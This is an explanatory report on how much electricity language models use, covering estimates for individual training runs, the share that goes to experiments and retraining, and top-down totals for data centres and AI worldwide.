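A large group of volunteers and researchers trained BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The usual figure for its training energy, 433 MWh, is an estimate. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat couldn't track power for the whole run, so in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023) they multiplied 1.08 million GPU-hours by the A100 GPU's rated power of 400 watts. The estimate leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building.

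Luccioni and colleagues measured the power of the part of the cluster that trained BLOOM. It drew 27 kilowatts with the servers off, for networking, cooling and maintenance. Turning the servers on added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, for a total of 200. They multiplied the sum of the first two amounts by the length of the run, which gave 257 MWh, and added this to the 433 MWh to get 690 MWh.

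That sum probably counts some energy twice, because a chip's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. A simpler calculation multiplies the measured power, 200 kilowatts, by the length of the run, about 2,820 hours on 384 GPUs, which gives 564 MWh. This is probably the best figure for BLOOM, if the measured power was typical of the whole run.

*BLOOM* (2022), the developers' own paper, compares BLOOM's 433 MWh with GPT-3's 1,287 MWh. The resulting ratio of about 3 is too high because the GPT-3 figure includes servers and the building, while the BLOOM figure covers only chips. Using 564 MWh for BLOOM lowers the ratio to 2.3.

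### Open models with published chip-hours

Many developers of open models use the method that was used for BLOOM. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first widely used family of language models, multiplies GPU-hours by GPU power and PUE. Its total of 2,638 MWh covers development of the whole family, so it isn't comparable with figures for single runs.

*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) describes estimates from rated power as an upper bound, because GPUs typically draw 60 to 80% of their rating. This bound applies only to the GPUs themselves. An estimate that leaves out the rest of the server can be too low for the whole system, as BLOOM's was by about a quarter.

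It is also easy to pick the wrong rating. The same paper lists 350 watts for the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and 700 watts for the H100. The lower rating probably belongs to a slower, plug-in version of the H800. If DeepSeek used the faster version, an estimate based on 350 watts would be half what it should be.

Apertus, a Swiss open model, is a larger and more recent example. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The developers assumed that each module, which combines a GPU with a processor, drew 560 watts, and estimated that the main training run used 5 GWh, not counting cooling.

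Its successor was trained from the earlier models rather than from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million logged GPU-hours, or 1.1 GWh, for this further training, and states that the figure excludes some phases with missing logs, post-training, evaluation, experiments and time when reserved chips sat idle.

### GPT-4, Grok 4 and the largest runs

Estimates for the largest closed models are much less certain, because outsiders have to infer the chip-hours as well as the power. Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, differ by a factor of up to ten. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an estimate of 7.2 GWh, while Aczel and colleagues give 50 to 70 GWh.

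The higher range is more plausible. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts the run at 57 million A100-hours. If each chip and its share of the server drew the maximum of 800 watts, the run would use 55 GWh at a PUE of 1.2. For the run to use only 7.2 GWh, each chip would have to average about 126 watts, including its share of server and data-center overhead, although an A100 alone is rated at 400 watts.

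The largest run with a detailed public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training, which gave 246 million H100-hours. It took the chip's maximum of 700 watts and multiplied by 2.03 for other computing equipment, 1.2 for PUE, and three quarters because average power in training is below the peak:

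246 million chip-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 310 GWh

Ostrovsky compares this with the energy that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison counts all energy used in the United States, including vehicle fuel, heating and industry, which comes to about 81,000 kWh per person. The energy used to train Grok 4 would also cover the household electricity of nearly 30,000 homes for a year. Both comparisons are correct, but the first makes the training run sound much smaller.

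Epoch AI warns that the chip-hour figure is significantly uncertain, because xAI's public statements were often vague. The figure may also be too low for the amount of computation, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have needed 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which is above the usual range. With 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, they would have needed a more ordinary 29%. If xAI used 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, the same computation would take about 400 million chip-hours and 510 GWh.

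Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, but developers may well have completed larger ones since then without publishing enough information to estimate their size. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's database to track the run with the highest estimated power, which was just over 100 megawatts in August 2026. At that power, a run would take about four months to use 310 GWh. The power needed for the largest runs has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI forecasts that the largest will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

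In the table, metered figures use power readings taken during training. Calculated figures combine the developer's data on chip-hours or speed with a value for power. Inferred figures depend on an outsider's estimate of how much computing the training took. None of the figures is meant to include experiments before the final run.

| Model | Energy (GWh) | Basis | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
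| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.29 | Calculated | Servers and building |
| LaMDA, 2022 | 0.45 | Calculated | Servers and building |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 0.43 | Calculated | Chips at rated power |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 0.56 | Partly metered: cluster power × length of run | Servers, network and cooling |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 7.2 | Inferred | Not stated |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 50–70 | Inferred | Not stated |
| OLMo 7B models, 2024 | 0.24 | Partly metered: one server, scaled up | Servers and building |
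| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 5 | Calculated | GPU and processor modules |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 310 | Inferred | Servers and building |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 100 | Inferred: a projection for "models like GPT-5" | Not stated |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | 1.1 | Calculated | GPU and processor modules, further training only |

The best-supported figures are all for fairly small runs. Estimates for the largest models are good enough to show that a run takes tens or hundreds of gigawatt-hours, but too rough to rank the models by energy use.

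### What the simple formula misses

The utilisation in the formula should be the average over the whole run, but developers often report only the figure for steady running, which excludes time spent on restarts and repairs. In a cluster with thousands of chips, failures are common, and a single failure can stop the whole job. The developers then reload the model from its last saved copy and repeat any work done since that copy was saved.

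The main Apertus run used around 6 million GPU-hours, not counting loading the model, failures, downtime and the effects of early performance problems. The developers estimate that a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Their energy estimate of 5 GWh uses the longer time. Using 6 million hours would give 3.4 GWh, about a third less. If the GPUs have the same peak speed as an H100, average utilisation falls from about 32% to 21% when the lost time is included. The extra energy is probably somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because a chip waiting for a restart draws less than 560 watts.

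Communication between chips also takes time, and the amount depends on how developers divide the work. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two methods. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip processes different examples and stores only a slice of the model, fetching the other slices as it needs them. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer. For the same number of tokens, tensor parallelism always had higher estimated energy use because the training took longer. The researchers extrapolated from small experiments and didn't expect their totals to match those of real runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. An energy estimate based only on counting operations would not include this difference, since the model does essentially the same arithmetic either way.

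Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model's attempts are scored, could be the biggest omission for recent models, because much of it is inference and runs at low utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, so even specialists know the figure only roughly.

In the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example, suppose a fifth of the operations were for reinforcement learning and ran at 10% utilisation. They would take 56 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the other four fifths at 35%. The total would rise from 80 million to 120 million chip-hours, and the energy from 112 to 169 GWh. If utilisation during reinforcement learning were 5%, the energy would be 247 GWh. The increase would be smaller if the chips drew less power during this stage, but applying the 35% figure to the whole run would still underestimate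 the energy.

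## How much energy goes into experiments, retraining and updates?

Most of the electricity used to develop a language model goes to tasks other than the final training run. In the best-documented recent case, the Olmo 3 family of open models, the final runs used about 16% of the total. No developer of the largest models has published a comparable figure, but three companies' spending on computing suggests the same pattern.

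Most of the rest goes to experiments. Developers can't skip much of this work, because a method that improves a small model may not help a large one, and testing whether it does takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this as the reason experiments take up most of AI companies' spending on computing.

### Final runs as a share of spending

The main evidence on commercial developers comes from Denain and Wu, who estimated how much of three companies' research-and-development (R&D) spending on computing went to final runs. Their method was roughly this:

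1. Take the company's R&D spending on computing over a year.
2. List the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, since the spending comes before the release.
3. Estimate the operations in each model's final run, including post-training, and convert them to chip-hours with an assumed utilisation.
4. Multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and divide by the spending from step 1.
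5. Repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unpublished operation counts.

| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less reliable because it comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents also spread $1 billion of research computing over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion. Without that adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12%.

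Denain and Wu say all three shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. With everything else at its central value, that range would move MiniMax's share from about 16% to 48%. Leaving out the Hailuo models gives 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

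For OpenAI, the largest uncertainty is GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of these ranges and the lowest price give a cost of $130 million, or 3% of OpenAI's R&D computing spending. The high ends and the highest price give $1.2 billion, or 24%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 9.6% figure is rough.

Companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to learn from. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and MiniMax's share is almost the same as Z.ai's when Hailuo is excluded.

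### Why a share of spending is not a share of energy

A company that rents a chip pays the same price whether the chip is calculating or idle. Chips are idle more during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. Idle chips draw less power, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the energy than of the spending, and an even smaller share of the computing operations.

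Suppose final training runs take 10% of a company's chip-hours and experiments take the rest, with chips achieving half the utilisation and drawing 15% less power in experiments than in final runs. Final runs then account for 12% of the energy and 18% of the operations, and for 10% of the spending if every chip-hour costs the same.

Price differences also make spending an imperfect measure of energy use. An older chip is usually cheaper to rent but uses more energy per operation, so a dollar spent on old chips can pay for more electricity than a dollar spent on new ones. Denain and Wu also compare an estimate at market prices with what the companies paid, so a company with a large discount would appear to spend more on final runs than it did. Z.ai's filing leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns, which would also make the share it spent on final runs look too high.

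### The OLMo measurements

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has published two accounts of the energy used for its OLMo language models. Both are based on power readings rather than prices.

In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) studied models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. They metered the GPUs in one server and used the readings to estimate energy use for the whole cluster and building, much as the developers of the first OLMo had. The 813 experimental runs used 459 MWh and the final runs 913 MWh, so experiments took a third of the energy. But six of the models counted under final runs were for internal experiments and were never released. Counting their 84 MWh as experimental raises the experimental share to 40%.

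The second account, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, covers Olmo 3, which has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in a chat version and a reasoning version. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) again metered only the GPUs. They multiplied the readings by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, and by a PUE of 1.2. The total was about 12.3 GWh, of which final runs used 1.95 GWh. The paper's carbon figures imply about 8.3 GWh for experiments and 2.0 GWh for generating training data.

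The data generation therefore used about as much energy as all the final runs together. It is the least certain part of the total. It ran on AMD chips in a separate supercomputer, and the researchers assumed a power draw of 200 watts for each half of a chip.

Excluding data generation, experiments took 82% of the GPU-hours and 81% of the GPU energy. The two shares are close because a GPU drew only about 8% less power in experiments than in final runs. If commercial developers' chips behave similarly, differences in power draw are a much smaller source of error in Denain and Wu's shares than uncertainty about prices and operations.

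The experimental share varied by stage:

| Stage | What the model learns from | GPU-hours (thousands) | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | 4,074 | 68% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | Smaller, selected sets of text | 2,481 | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 300 | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 67 | 97% |
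| Reinforcement learning | Its own scored attempts | 1,413 | 92% |
| All stages | | 8,335 | 82% |

In the 2025 figures, experiments used half as much energy as the final runs, which is a third of the total, or 41% if measured in GPU-hours. The later paper by Morrison and colleagues puts that earlier share at about 50% of all computation, so the rise was steeper than it states. The paper attributes the rise to the larger number of stages, each with its own settings to test. Extra stages can't explain all of it, because experiments took 68% of the GPU-hours in pretraining alone. Pretraining and mid-training together account for three quarters of all the experimental GPU-hours.

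The Olmo 3 result falls within the range for the three companies, where 77 to 90% of spending went to something other than final runs. This agreement is encouraging because the estimates use very different methods. But the institute's models are far smaller than OpenAI's, and it publishes its research in detail, so it may work differently from a commercial developer.

### How power varies during development

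GPU power varies widely, even within one run. In the 2025 study, each H100 GPU drew over 600 watts, more than 85% of its maximum, while training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The draw fell to just over 100 watts each time the software saved a copy of the model. Measuring power only while the GPUs were busy would therefore overstate the run's average.

Power draw also differs between training stages. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues recorded averages of 620 to 649 watts per GPU in pretraining but only 272 to 361 watts in preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning used two groups of GPUs. One generated trial answers at about 600 watts per GPU. The other adjusted the parameters and drew only 130 to 220 watts per GPU, because it spent about three quarters of its time waiting for answers.

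Those answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models. As a result, the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as for the chat version, and 87% of that energy went into generating answers. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because using a fixed multiplier of 1.74 means assuming that the power used by the rest of a server falls in proportion when its GPUs wait. The power used by fans, memory and processors generally doesn't fall that much.

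Reinforcement learning accounted for only about 6% of the energy used in Olmo 3's final runs, but 17% of all GPU-hours when experiments are included.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and replacement

A model's parameters stay fixed after release, so operators may train it again to keep up with changes, such as new slang for a translation model or new kinds of fraud for a fraud detector. They also train models again to support new products, or to correct errors and unsafe behaviour. They can do this in three ways, which use very different amounts of energy.

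- **Full retraining** starts from scratch on updated data. It repeats the energy of the final run, but the developer already knows which design and settings work, so it can skip most of the experiments.
- **Fine-tuning** continues from the existing parameters, usually on much less data.
- **Replacement** retires the model in favour of a successor. The successor has its own final run and usually its own experiments, so this option tends to use the most energy.

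The categories overlap because a new model can start from its predecessor's parameters. For example, the further training that produced Apertus 1.5 used about a fifth as much energy as the original model's main training run.

The stages of Olmo 3 give an idea of what updates of different sizes might use. These figures are for the 32-billion-parameter model's first training, but an update would involve the same kinds of work:

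| Work | Energy (MWh) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 1,423 | 100% |
| All post-training specific to the reasoning version | 98 | 7% |
| Mid-training and training on long texts | 67 | 5% |
| All post-training specific to the chat version | 5.7 | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on example instructions | 0.9 | 0.06% |

A small update can thus take less than a thousandth of the energy of pretraining, but these figures cover only the runs that worked. Supervised fine-tuning across the whole Olmo 3 project took 14 times as many GPU-hours as the final fine-tuning runs alone. A developer can avoid most of that extra computation by reusing a proven recipe instead of having to find a new one for each update.

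### Models that need constant retraining

Retraining matters most for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. New items appear constantly and people's interests shift, so a model trained on last month's clicks soon becomes less accurate.

Meta has published more than most companies about the energy used for experiments, retraining and updates. In *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2018), Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues reported that the company retrained its translation models weekly, its news feed ranking models daily and its search models hourly. In *Sustainable AI* (2022), Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, also at Meta, reported that experiments and training took about 29% of the energy used for one large recommendation model, while data handling and inference took the rest. Both papers describe systems that are now several years old.

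The energy used for retraining depends on how often it happens as well as how much each round takes:

yearly retraining energy = original training energy × fraction used each time × times per year

If a model is retrained monthly and each retraining run uses a tenth of the original training energy, retraining uses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 times the original energy each year. If the original run took 5 GWh, retraining would add 6 GWh a year. After three years, retraining would have used 18 GWh, and the original run would account for 22% of the training total.

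Small but frequent updates can add up to more energy than the original training. Retraining daily at 1% of the original energy would use 3.65 times the original energy in a year. But repeating Olmo 3's chat post-training every month would add only about 5% of the pretraining energy.

### What is missing for the largest models

No frontier developer has published the energy it uses for experiments, for fine-tuning after release, or for retraining, so outside estimates are very uncertain. To estimate OpenAI's spending on final runs, Epoch AI assumed that the company's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much computation as the models they were built on. For other updates to GPT-4o, it assumed a range of 1% to 100%.

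These companies probably maintain their models mainly by replacing them. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Much of the energy that another company would record as retraining is therefore recorded, if at all, as development of the next model. Financial totals don't separate the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much went to final runs, experiments or updates.

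Scaling up from a final training run gives only a rough sense of a company's total development energy. If a 100 GWh run accounted for 9.6 to 22.6% of that energy, the total would be about 440 to 1,040 GWh. The estimate is rough because the percentages are shares of spending and cover all the models a company released in a year.

The ratio can also change quickly. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's projected R&D spending on computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's development energy was almost certainly rising, but an estimate that applied the 2024 ratio to GPT-5's final run would have shown it falling.

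## How much electricity does AI use in total?

AI probably used around 150 TWh of electricity in 2025, a little under a third of all data centre use and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. This estimate is based on the International Energy Agency's model of data centres, not on direct metering. It covers data centres designed around AI chips, so it only approximates the electricity used by AI.

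Companies rarely publish how many tasks their models perform, so researchers usually cannot estimate total electricity use from the bottom up, by multiplying the energy per task by the number of tasks. Instead, they mostly work from the top down, starting from the equipment, the buildings or the companies' own figures for electricity use.

### Counting servers

The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship to data centres. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, take the same approach for the United States and set out their assumptions in detail. Their method is roughly this:

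1. Get the number of servers and accelerators shipped each year from market research firms.
2. Add up the shipments of recent years, leaving out machines old enough to have retired. The researchers assume that AI accelerators last five years.
3. Estimate each type of server's average power from its rated power, its idle power and how hard it works.
4. Add storage and network equipment, then the building's cooling and electrical losses.
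5. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year.

Smith and colleagues estimated the 2024 total at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity. They call their model "bottom-up" because it starts from individual devices, but it is top-down in the sense that it does not measure what the devices are used for.

The estimate of average power is the weakest step in the projection. The researchers assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that servers used for inference will run at 20% of their capacity on average in 2030. If power rises in a straight line between idle and full load, an inference server would average 36% of its rated power. Raising both assumptions to 30% would bring that average to 51%, and it raises the projection for all US data centres in 2030 by 20%. Assuming a four-year lifetime for accelerators lowers the projection by 9%, and assuming 15% fewer accelerators lowers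 it by 11%. Together, the most extreme assumptions lower the projection by 20% or raise it by 30%.

The shipment data can also be wrong, so even totals for past years may be revised. The laboratory's estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range it published earlier, mainly because its data suppliers cut their figures for GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and it changed its assumptions about inference servers.

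### Counting chips

A narrower method counts only the accelerators and multiplies their number by the power each one draws, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. With Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4, a million H100s would draw about 1.7 GW at peak and 1.3 GW on average, or 11 TWh a year.

This method isolates AI hardware whatever building it is in, but a purchased chip is not necessarily running. It may sit in a warehouse until a building or grid connection is ready, and outsiders don't know when operators switch old chips off. Some chips never go on sale because large companies design them for their own use. Smith and colleagues added these to their model only in the 2026 update.

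### Adding up company reports

The IEA also adds up the electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, using the companies' reports. In 2024 the four companies used 110 TWh, 20% more than the year before and about a quarter of what all data centres used. Company accounts should be closer to meter readings than any model is, but part of this sum is also an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water use.

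The reports are also published late. None of the four companies' figures for 2025 were available when the IEA wrote its 2026 report. A company's total also covers all of its computing, so it doesn't show how much electricity went to AI.

### Counting buildings

Satellite images, building permits and applications for grid connections can help estimate how much data-centre capacity exists, is under construction or is planned. The IEA used images to track 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each planned for 600 MW to 5 GW. Their finished floor space tripled in 18 months, and the IEA estimates that their combined capacity passed 6 GW. An image can show that a building is complete, but not how many servers are inside it. Operators fill their sites gradually, and they often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

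Applications for grid connections are a much worse guide to current use. In Texas, large customers, mainly data centres, had asked for about 63 GW of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand the state's grid has met is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built.

The most common error with buildings is to treat rated capacity as actual use. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to US data centres in 2025, including those that mine cryptocurrency, at 64.4 GW. If they had drawn that much all year, they would have used 564 TWh, more than the IEA's total for the whole world. The 64.4 GW is therefore almost certainly a measure of capacity or peak demand. Turning capacity into energy requires a load factor, the average draw as a share of capacity:

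annual electricity = capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor

### The Harvard-led study of 403 sites

The load factor does most of the work in Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study that *Nature Sustainability* published in November 2026. Hyperscale data centres are the largest class, run by or for the big cloud and internet companies. The researchers estimated that 403 of them used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, or 1.8% of US electricity. Their June 2026 manuscript gives the method:

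1. Obtain a list of 675 hyperscale sites from Baxtel, a company that sells information on data centres.
2. Match each address to a building outline on a public map and check it against aerial and satellite images. This left 403 sites with a known floor area.
3. Take each site's capacity from Baxtel's records. Six sites had none, so the researchers estimated theirs from floor area, climate and grid region.
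4. Multiply the capacity by 8,760 hours and by a load factor.

Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reports that the researchers identified the sites using satellite imagery. That gives the images too large a role. They helped to confirm that a building was there and looked like a data centre, but nearly all the capacity figures came from Baxtel. The team had no way to see how hard each building was running, as Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, explains, so it calculated the total for four load factors:

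| Load factor | Electricity (TWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 67.7 | Ordinary servers, in a building designed for their rated power |
| 0.58 (central) | 81.8 | Ordinary servers, in a building designed for their measured maximum |
| 0.663 | 93.5 | An estimate for servers alone, applied to the whole building |
| 0.70 | 98.6 | Sites with a lot of AI training |

The 403 sites have a combined capacity of about 16 GW. At full power all year they would use 141 TWh, so mistaking capacity for use would raise the central estimate by more than 70%. Capacity exceeds use by this much because designers size a building's wiring and cooling for the hottest days, add a safety margin and leave room for more servers.

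The central value of 0.58 relies on modelling by Alex Newkirk of Berkeley Lab. Guidi and colleagues checked it with a separate calculation based on local PUE values, which gave 0.59. The match gives only limited support, because both calculations use Berkeley Lab's figures for how servers behave. The check also assumes a design margin of 30%, and nobody compared the result with a site's electricity bill.

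The central value also assumes that the sites run ordinary servers. Newkirk's modelling gives 0.62 to 0.75 for sites that train AI, so if many of the 403 sites were already used mainly for AI, their true electricity use would be nearer the top of the range. The study can't show how much of the 82 TWh went to AI, because operators don't disclose what each site is used for.

The range of 68 to 99 TWh reflects only uncertainty about the load factor. It doesn't account for the 272 sites the researchers had to leave out, or for errors in Baxtel's capacity figures, which others can't check site by site because of a confidentiality agreement. The researchers compare their central estimate with the roughly 120 TWh that IEA figures imply for all US hyperscale sites in 2024, and find that it covers 68% of that total. They still don't call it a lower bound, because the load factor could be too high.

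The 1.8% share depends on the figure for total national electricity use. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that the country used about 4,100 TWh in 2024, which would make 82 TWh 2.0% of the total.

The estimate is also old for this industry. Edwards reports that Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, warned that electricity use in 2026 could already be substantially larger. His warning is consistent with growth at the IEA's 21 AI sites, which gained at least 4 GW in 18 months, a quarter of the capacity of all 403 sites in the study.

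### Data centres, AI-focused data centres and AI

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. It expects AI-focused centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so their 2025 use can't have been much above 155 TWh. At that level, they would account for 32% of the total and about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh increase from 2024.

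Data centres run websites, email, file storage and business software as well as AI. The IEA counts a data centre as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators for training and running AI models, but such a site can still do other work. Some AI also runs in ordinary data centres or on laptops, phones and cars. The 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres therefore includes electricity used for other work and omits electricity used for AI elsewhere. These two errors partly cancel, but their sizes are unknown.

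Ostrovsky reports a figure from Epoch AI that AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. The article doesn't show how Epoch AI arrived at this figure, and the comparison with peak demand suggests that it may be capacity rather than average use.

The figure is at least compatible with the IEA's. Using 155 TWh in a year means drawing 18 GW on average, and another year of 50% growth would raise that to 27 GW in 2026. Ostrovsky also puts AI at "a few percent" of US electricity. If that means 2 to 4%, the average draw would be 9 to 19 GW in the United States. The country has about half of the world's data-centre capacity, so the worldwide draw would be perhaps 19 to 37 GW. These ranges are wide enough to overlap even if one of the estimates were off by half.

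| Source | Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 485 TWh | All data centres, worldwide | 2025 |
| IEA | about 155 TWh (implied) | AI-focused data centres, worldwide | 2025 |
| Ostrovsky | Tens of GW | AI computing, worldwide | Mid-2026 |
| IEA | 110 TWh | Four large companies, worldwide | 2024 |
| Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh | US data centres, without cryptocurrency | 2024 |
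| S&P Global | 64.4 GW | Grid power for US data centres, with cryptocurrency | 2025 |
| Guidi and colleagues | 82 TWh (68–99) | 403 US hyperscale sites | May 2024 – April 2025 |

Estimates for the same country can also differ. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts US data centres at 256 TWh, or 6% of the country's electricity, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. Smith and colleagues put them at 192 TWh. If the higher figure is for 2025, a year of growth at 17% would explain about half of the gap. The IEA's estimate for 2024 was much closer to Smith and colleagues', at about 200 TWh. But the IEA and Berkeley Lab both use data from the research firm Omdia, so an error in that data could affect both.

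The company reports are less consistent with the 120 TWh implied for hyperscale sites in the United States, which is more than Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported using worldwide. Both figures can be right only if other companies account for a large share of hyperscale computing, or if the reports leave out much of the electricity the four companies use in rented buildings.

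### Ten billion queries a day

Totals like these are hard to square with the small amount of energy in a chatbot answer. The IEA illustrates the problem by supposing that people send 10 billion queries a day and that each uses 1 Wh:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

Ten billion prompts a day, at one watt-hour each, would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use. Both figures are high estimates. Ten billion is about the number of internet searches made worldwide each day, and four times the number of daily prompts ChatGPT was reported to receive in mid-2025. One watt-hour is about three times OpenAI's figure for an average query.

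Errors in the top-down totals can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, because Smith and colleagues' most extreme assumptions change their result by only 20 to 30%. The rest of the electricity must be going to something other than simple queries.

About 330 of the 485 TWh went to ordinary computing outside AI-focused data centres. This is the best-supported part of the explanation, because the IEA's model counts servers with and without accelerators separately. It is fairer to compare the 3.65 TWh for queries with the 155 TWh used by AI-focused sites, but it is still only 2.4% of that total. Queries would have to average 42 Wh each to use all 155 TWh.

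Developing models takes a sizeable part of the remaining 150 TWh. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, this would buy 3 to 6 billion chip-hours, which would use 4 to 8 TWh at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. One company's development work may have used more electricity than answering 10 billion queries a day. Five developers on the same scale would use 21 to 42 TWh, but this estimate is based only on OpenAI's expected spending.

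Generating 100 million videos a day would use 7.3 TWh a year at 200 Wh per video, which is within the range that Chung and colleagues measured. It is unknown whether people generate close to that many. The IEA lists video among the likely uses of new capacity but does not say how many videos are generated.

Agents can't have been the main explanation for the gap in 2025 either. At about 100 Wh per task, double the IEA's GPU-only figure for an agent with reasoning, 100 million tasks a day would use as much electricity as 10 billion simple queries. Filling the gap would take about 4 billion tasks a day, well above the number of prompts ChatGPT received in mid-2025. More than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much energy agents use, because an agent can keep working when nobody is waiting for it. Agents probably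 explain growth in 2026 better than they explain the total in 2025.

Recommendation systems are the hardest to assess. They run whenever someone opens a feed or sees an advertisement, so they must make far more predictions than chatbots give answers, but each prediction takes much less computing. Meta's papers on its own recommendation models give no total for the industry, and the IEA lists recommendation engines as a use of AI without estimating their share. Some of these models run in ordinary data centres, and the electricity they use there would not account for any of this gap.

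Idle chips add to all of these uses. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, an inference server with no requests would use more than half as much energy as it does in normal service. Idling took 48% of the energy for live requests in Lei and colleagues' cluster but only about 10% at Google, whose per-prompt figure already includes it. Doubling the 3.65 TWh to allow for idling gives 7.3 TWh, so idle chips add substantially to the total but can't explain a fortyfold gap. A grid connection with no servers behind it uses almost no electricity, which partly explains why companies want so many more gigawatts than their queries seem to need.

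Roughly 100 of the 155 TWh still has no identified use after counting 21 to 42 TWh for development, video and agents at the volumes above, and text queries doubled to account for waiting. Recommendation systems could account for some of the remainder, and so could text models that businesses run on documents, code and customer messages, which public counts of chatbot prompts miss. The volumes for video and agents are only illustrations, so the true remainder could be much smaller or somewhat larger. The companies that have published energy per query could narrow this uncertainty, but the IEA notes that none of them has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these kinds of work.

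## Is more of the electricity spent on developing models or on running them?

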